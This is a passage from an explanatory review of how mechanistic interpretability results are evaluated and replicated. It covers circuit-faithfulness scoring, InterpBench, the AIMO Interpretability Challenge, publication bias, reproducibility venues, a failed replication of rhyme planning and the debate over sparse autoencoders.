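Fixing the scoring rules also has a drawback. All the circuit results use counterfactual activations as replacements, which presumably favours methods that use the same replacements in their search. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it used averages. The version that used averages may be worse, or it may measure something different.

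### Models with known circuits

None of these scores can show whether a method found the right circuit, because nobody knows the right circuit for IOI in Llama-3.1. Even the published circuit in GPT-2 small is one research group's best account. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, avoids this problem by using small transformers trained to carry out each step of a known algorithm in components chosen in advance. Researchers can then compare the circuit a method finds directly with the known one.

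MIB includes InterpBench as an additional test, and the ranking there differs from the ranking by faithfulness. Higher scores are better, and random circuits scored 0.44. The version of EAP-IG that interpolates between activations came first with 0.81. EAP with average activations scored 0.78, EAP with counterfactual activations scored 0.73, and the version of EAP-IG that interpolates between inputs scored 0.71. On language models, the order of these last three by CMD was reversed. No team in the shared task has an InterpBench score, so we don't know whether ensembles or bootstrap selection bring a circuit closer to the true circuit.

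After testing the faithfulness score on the published IOI circuit, Geng and colleagues repeated the test on ten InterpBench models. The planted circuits gave the same answers as the full models on at least 97% of new prompts. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the altered circuit that agreed less often with the full model received the higher faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the model. Replacing activations with zeros was much less reliable. In one model, it gave an altered circuit a higher score than the planted one in 72% of comparisons, although these altered circuits agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often on average.

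The problem also affected circuits from automated searches. On four tasks in ordinary language models, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was the worse one in 13% to 24% of pairs from the same method, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the unusual inputs a circuit receives when everything around it has changed. They picked 100 persistent errors and restored some of the circuits' normal inputs, which removed 96 of the errors. These comparisons were within a method, so they don't show how often a leaderboard ranks two methods in the wrong order, but they do suggest caution about small gaps in scores.

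A transformer trained to have a built-in circuit that follows a diagram may have fewer backup components and less overlap between tasks than one that learned from text, so a method could do well on InterpBench and badly on Llama-3.1. The "known" circuit also depends on whether it is described as components or as connections. InterpBench specifies components, but Geng and colleagues needed connections. Copying only the connections in the diagram could leave out signals that the model uses, so they had to keep every outgoing connection of each component.

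### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

When there is no answer key, organisers can also ask entrants to predict a model's behaviour and then check the predictions. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) describe a competition of this kind in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, using problems and models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest in which AI systems solve olympiad problems. They argue that benchmarks like MIB and InterpBench are too controlled to teach us much about the most capable models.

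Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. They have to predict whether the model will still be right after the change. To produce the changed versions, mathematicians rewrite each problem as a short program. For one problem, about a triangle with given side lengths, the program computes the right answer for any permitted lengths. The organisers can therefore generate as many variants as they like and test the model on them. If it gets most of them wrong, they label its original success as not robust. They leave out unclear cases, which makes the task cleaner but easier than judging a model in practice.

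The score is accuracy, the share of cases an entry labels correctly. The plan was to use at least eight models, with 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the test, which gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. The task has a main track and a track for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

In MIB, entrants run their method themselves and upload the result. In this task, they submit a program, which the organisers run on their own servers without internet access, with a limit of one hour per problem on eight GPUs. The limit caps the computing a method can use, and having the organisers run the program ensures that someone other than the inventors has run the method before it gets a score.

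Štefánik and colleagues tried two baselines on a model with 8 billion parameters. Guessing would score 50%. A probe on the model's activations scored at most 58.4% ± 7.5 points, so it may be no better than guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence during reasoning scored 69.2% ± 10.1 points.

As the confidence baseline suggests, a team could win the challenge without learning anything about the model's mechanisms, because the rules allow entrants to use token probabilities and any other statistics about the output. This is the challenge's main weakness as a test of interpretability. Štefánik and colleagues expect that outputs on the original problem will usually not be enough, but acknowledge that this is an assumption. An entry that relies on activations would need to beat the best entry that doesn't before its accuracy counted as evidence in favour of interpretability.

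The test set is also smaller than it looks. If its 240 cases were independent, an accuracy of 69% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. But the cases come from only 30 problems, and a problem that is easy to disturb will probably affect several models, so the real margin is wider. The organisers plan to report bootstrap confidence intervals and paired tests between entries, which the 2025 shared task did not have. For the intervals to be realistic, the bootstrap should resample whole problems rather than single cases.

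The website of the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* listed 25 October 2026 as the entry deadline and 11 December as the workshop date. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December.

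## Publishing replications and failed generalisation

Journals and conferences rarely publish negative results, whereas a leaderboard lists the entries that did badly along with those that did well. A researcher who tries a published steering method on a new model and gets no effect often drops the project without writing it up, so other people can't tell how many groups have tried the method and failed.

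### Why failures stay hidden

One reason is that machine-learning conferences reward novelty. NeurIPS, one of the largest, acknowledges in its announcement *MLRC 2026* (2026) that reproducibility studies don't propose new architectures, beat records or introduce datasets. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that checking parts of other people's papers takes time and money and brings little prestige. A failure also takes more work to write up than a success, because the researcher has to rule out bugs, bad settings and a model that is too weak for the task.

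When people do report failures, they often do so where few others will find them, such as on Discord servers, in threads on X or in comments under blog posts. Lan and colleagues give the example of a comment on the forum LessWrong about the IOI circuit. A researcher had re-tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other prompts that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. This recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The commenter wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers, and someone may have worked it out since, but a reader of the original paper wouldn't know.

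Lan and colleagues also cite the online discussion of Heap and colleagues' paper on random networks, where another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that "this experiment has been done at least 3 times". The number of papers on a question can therefore be a poor guide to how many times researchers have tried to answer it.

Publishing failed replications matters because a few false claims will pass any statistical test. Suppose 20 groups independently test a false claim, such as that a certain steering vector makes models more truthful, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only the successful group publishes, readers see one significant result and nothing against it, even though all 20 groups did their tests correctly. A researcher who tries 12 circuits can correct for the 12 attempts,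 but nobody can correct for these 20 tests because the other 19 were never reported.

The same paper can be strong or weak evidence depending on these unseen attempts. Suppose a true claim passes the test 80% of the time, and a reader initially thinks the claim has a 25% chance of being true.

- If only one group tried, a success is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. The reader should now give the claim an 84% chance.
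- If 20 groups tried and only successes reach print, a true claim was almost certain to produce at least one success, but a false one also had a 64% chance. The ratio is about 1.6, and the reader should give the claim only a 34% chance.

If all 20 groups had published, readers would see one success instead of the roughly 16 expected if the claim were true, and they could safely reject the claim.

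Selective publication also exaggerates effects that are real. Suppose a vector improves accuracy by 5 percentage points, and a typical study measures this with a standard error of 5 points. Only estimates above about 10 points are significant, so the published estimates are at least about twice the true effect. Someone who later measures the effect correctly may think the original finding failed to replicate.

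### The BlackboxNLP special track and challenge

BlackboxNLP added a special track on reproducibility and reliability to its 2026 workshop. In the *Call for Papers* (2026), the organisers asked for papers that reproduce an established interpretability result and add to it, for example with a statistical analysis of the effect size or experiments on new models and datasets. They write that such incremental work is usually hard to publish but a great service to researchers. They particularly wanted random baselines and other controls, effect sizes, and tests of generalisation. Papers could be up to six pages long and were reviewed double-blind.

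Six pages is short for a study that has to describe both the original experiment and the new one. However, BlackboxNLP set no limit on appendices in the final version, so authors could put full results and settings there.

The accompanying Reproducibility Challenge suggested four themes. The questions in the last column apply them to a paper on steering.

| Theme | What an entrant does | A question about a steering paper |
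| --- | --- | --- |
| Baselines | Tunes the original baselines harder, or adds trivial or newer ones | Does a prompt work as well as the vector? |
| Ablation | Removes parts of the method, using the original code | Which steps of the procedure produce the effect? |
| Generalisability | Tries other models, tasks or software | Does the vector work in another model family? |
| Benchmarking and evaluation | Adds other metrics or human judges | Do people find the steered text more useful? |

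"Ablation" here means removing parts of the researchers' method, not parts of the model.

BlackboxNLP welcomed negative results as evidence about where a claim stops applying. The organisers also wrote that the challenge was meant to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity. This may make the original authors more willing to help, but entrants should still say so when their results put the original conclusion in doubt, as when a random baseline does as well as the published method.

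### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS

NeurIPS made reproducibility an official track of its 2026 conference. The track grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau launched in 2018. In early editions, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. Students did much of this work, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around it. The organisers found that the most useful submissions examined specific claims and tried them in new settings, rather than only judging whether a paper was reproducible.

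According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), authors submit to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) rather than directly to the conference. After TMLR accepts a paper and certifies it as a reproducibility study, the conference committee checks it lightly, mainly to see whether it fits the track. Authors could register interest while TMLR was still reviewing the paper or put it forward after acceptance, and TMLR's editors could also nominate papers. For 2026, TMLR's decision had to arrive by 30 September.

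This takes longer than a workshop submission, but authors can revise their work in response to reviewers, and they get a journal publication even if NeurIPS doesn't select it. Confirmations, partial replications and failures are all eligible.

The NeurIPS track is narrower in that submissions must concern papers published in top machine-learning conferences and journals since 2025. This excludes the original IOI study and apparently Anthropic's study of rhyme planning, which the company published on its own site. Replications of either would fit the BlackboxNLP track. NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing code but does not require it, which is odd for a track on reproducibility.

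### How to write up a failure

Jacopin's test of rhyme planning in small open models is a good example of how to report a result that didn't generalise. He submitted an earlier version to the BlackboxNLP special track, and several of the best parts of the current version are responses to the track's reviewers.

Jacopin begins by splitting the original claim into three parts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, steering changed the rhyme only when applied at one position, that position was the line break, and features for the planned word were active there before the model wrote the line. The first part alone would also be true of a model that chooses its rhyme at the last moment. The split let him report that the first part held in the open models but that he could not reproduce the other two.

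*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) similarly moves from GPT-2 to a second model, DistilGPT-2. It reports that the effect on held-out data survived but that the evidence that the effect was specific was weaker. The paper comes with a file that links every quantitative statement to the exact result behind it, so a reader who doubts a number can trace it.

A reader next needs to know what the new study kept and what it changed.

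| | Original study | Jacopin's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters |
| Transcoder | 30 million features | Six open transcoders, 10 to 2,000 times smaller |
| Choice of features | Traced back from the model's completion | Matched to the words they make more likely |
| Intervention | Suppress features for the planned word and add one for another word, at an unstated strength | The same design, at eight strengths |
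| Prompt | The model writes the whole line | Ends just before the rhyme in most tests, and at the line break in others |

The choice of features is the most important difference. Jacopin looked for features that directly promote a rhyming word, so he could have missed a plan that the model stores in another form. The features he tried to suppress were also inactive at the position where steering worked, so his intervention there pushed the model in two directions at once instead of removing an active plan, as the original intervention was supposed to do.

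Before reporting a failure, a researcher should ideally recover the original result in the original model, because otherwise the failure may be due to faulty new code. Jacopin couldn't do this with Claude, so he instead compared his transcoder code with an existing implementation. The two matched on all 90 top features he checked.

A replication using the prompts and settings of Maar and colleagues first reproduced their result in Llama 3.2 3B, where a steering vector lowered the rhyme rate from 60% to 30%. In Gemma 2 2B, the same kind of vector raised the rate by 20 points. A bug is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the method had just worked in Llama. But the sample was small. The 30-point drop came from six changed poems, which implies about 20 poems in total, so the increase in Gemma may come from only about four.

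A report of a failure also has to state how large an effect the test could have missed. In one experiment, Jacopin steered the model at the line break and then let it write the whole next line. He first used one prompt and 20 lines per condition, which could not distinguish an effect on up to 40% of lines from no effect. A reviewer asked him to calculate this limit, and he reran the experiment with 8,640 lines. The new version could detect an effect on about 6% of lines or fewer in all four set-ups, and on under 2% in two of them. The original study had reported that 70% of lines ended in the injected word.

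In the larger experiment, adding a feature for "around" in one set-up with Gemma made that word the first in 703 of 720 lines, but the model then usually carried on as before, as in "Around the beach he soon found out."

Jacopin decided in advance to count lines whose last word belongs to the same rhyme group as "around". With steering, this count rose from 21 to 38, but some of these lines ended in "around" itself. Without them, the count went from 17 to 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Under a stricter rule that excluded every line containing "around", the count fell from 17 to 0. This doesn't support his conclusion that steering removed genuine rhymes, because only 17 of the 720 steered lines lacked the word, and at the normal rate you would expect fewer than one of those to rhyme with it. Readers can check this because he published the results of all six counting rules and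 labelled the recount as exploratory.

In his last test, Jacopin used no features. He took two poems that differed only in the final word of the third line, and replaced Gemma's activations at the line break in one with those from the other. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. He calculates that the test would have detected a rate of 1.4%. However, the lines came from only seven pairings of prompts, so the result is less certain for other poems than that figure suggests.

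The reviewers also objected to the earlier version's conclusion that these models improvise their rhymes. Failing to find a plan doesn't prove that there isn't one, and Jacopin now writes that he did "not recover" a plan at the line break.

The claim that survives is that, in these small models, steering works only at or right next to the end of the prompt. This pattern is only partly specific to the real feature, since random features also had their largest effect there. In Gemma, however, random features never raised the probability of their own word above 0.0004%, compared with 48% for the real feature. In five of the seven combinations of model and transcoder, the real feature's effect was too small to change what the model wrote.

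Mistakes in the new study belong in the write-up too, so that anyone who reuses the code can check whether their results have the same problem. Jacopin discloses that his older code read activations from the wrong place and reported three rhyme features as active when their true activation was zero. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, discloses that a program had kept reading outdated files, so an apparent difference between two text collections was really a difference between two samples that shared only 7 of 240 features.

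That critique also limits its claims to what five papers report in their methods sections. The original authors may have run a control without mentioning it, so "The paper reports no random baseline" is a safer sentence than "the authors did not run one". It's also easy for the original authors to answer.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

A published failure can be useful even if later work seems to contradict it. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* as a blog post. They tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the training data. They trained some probes on autoencoder features and others directly on the model's activations. The probes trained on activations did better,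 especially on the new kinds of prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not call them useless.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similarly discouraging result that January, for steering as well as detection. Of the methods it compared for making a model write about a given concept, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

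Later that year, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov responded with *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but increasing a feature that responds to text about the sea doesn't necessarily make the model write about the sea. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov therefore gave each feature two scores, one for how well it describes the input and one for how clearly it affects the output. Few features scored highly on both. When they discarded features with a weak effect on the output, steering worked two to three times as well and was competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

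This doesn't conflict with the Google DeepMind result, because one study is about detecting something in a prompt and the other is about changing what the model writes. A feature could be good for one task and bad for the other. If the features that detect a concept are rarely the ones that produce it, we should expect results on the two tasks to differ.

The conflict with AxBench is more direct, since both studies concern steering, but it is only partial. AxBench showed that autoencoders did badly when features were chosen in the usual way, and the later paper showed that this selection method caused much of the failure. The later paper did not show that autoencoders beat a prompt, which was the best method in AxBench. Discarding features may also leave some concepts with no usable feature, and a fair comparison would count those as failures.

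Jacopin's experiments suggest that choosing the right feature is still an unsolved problem. In one small Qwen3 model, he replaced the feature that best fitted the whole rhyme group with the one closest to the target word. Steering then raised the word's probability to 33,860 times its normal level, compared with 3.5 times before, though the probability was still under 1%. In another test, the feature for the whole group worked three times better than the one for the word.

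BlackboxNLP cites the paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov as a sign that "negative results need not be the end of the story". The three researchers were able to improve on the standard method because others had published clear evidence that it didn't work.

### Continuous collaborative reviewing

Even with new venues, many useful results will be too small for a paper. Lan and colleagues propose supplementing peer review with an online platform where researchers could post and revise such results at any time, along with criticisms, partial results and replications. Their motivating example is a pair of peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn certain operations from algebra. Resolving the disagreement took a third study, in 2025, which concluded that each account was partly right and that the first two studies' methods had made their results impossible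 to compare.

The platform would also produce guidelines. Someone might propose that every circuit study should run a particular test, and others would argue for or against it by linking to experiments. Professional auditors could draw on the guidelines that survived this debate. The platform would also record what each claim depends on, down to a specific experiment or plot. If an experiment turned out to be flawed, the platform would alert people who follow the claims that rely on it. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could help trace these links, with people checking their work.

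In their proposal, Lan and colleagues call an exact repeat a "replication" and a repeat under varied conditions a "reproduction", roughly the reverse of the ACM's current definitions. A platform that collects both would first need to settle which definitions to use.

To show how an audit might work, they describe an invented study of a model that reads patients' symptoms and flags possible heart attacks. Its researchers patch activations and measure how much the probability of "urgent" rises. The auditors find the prompts and code sound, but object to the metric. Suppose patching raises the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 30%, and that of "not urgent" also from 10% to 30%. The patch appears to triple the model's tendency to answer "urgent", but the model is still evenly split between the two answers. The logit difference would show this, because it stays at zero. In the invented study,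 several components that seemed important turn out not to affect the decision, so the auditors reject the main claim and ask for a new study.

Critics could say that it is too early for standards, or that the methods change too fast. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines would begin as drafts, that nobody should rely on them before they have been tried in practice, and that general techniques such as patching and steering will probably outlast any particular tool. This is convincing for basic requirements, like stating which ablation procedure a study used, but less so for numerical thresholds, such as the minimum circuit stability of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggested and that almost none of their own circuits met.

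Another worry is that rules would be too rigid for exploratory work. Lan and colleagues agree that a young field benefits from free exploration, and want only minimal requirements, each with a justification that anyone can challenge. A study that couldn't meet a requirement would include a note about the added uncertainty. But reviewers under time pressure may still treat the guidelines as a checklist. Labelling a study as exploratory from the start would give it some protection, provided its conclusions are also modest.

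The proposal deals less well with cost. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles listing people's reviews and replications would motivate them to contribute, as profiles do on the programming sites Stack Overflow and GitHub. Profiles would help only if employers and funders valued them, and they wouldn't pay for computing time. Lan and colleagues concede that exhaustive tests of the largest models could be prohibitively expensive, and they haven't yet recruited users or run a trial. Second Look Research, an organisation that aims to publish open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies, is trying a more centralised approach that depends less on volunteers.

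A platform alone would also not remove publication bias, because groups could still post only their successes. Registering each test before running it would help more, since anyone could then count the attempts and ask what happened to those with no published result.
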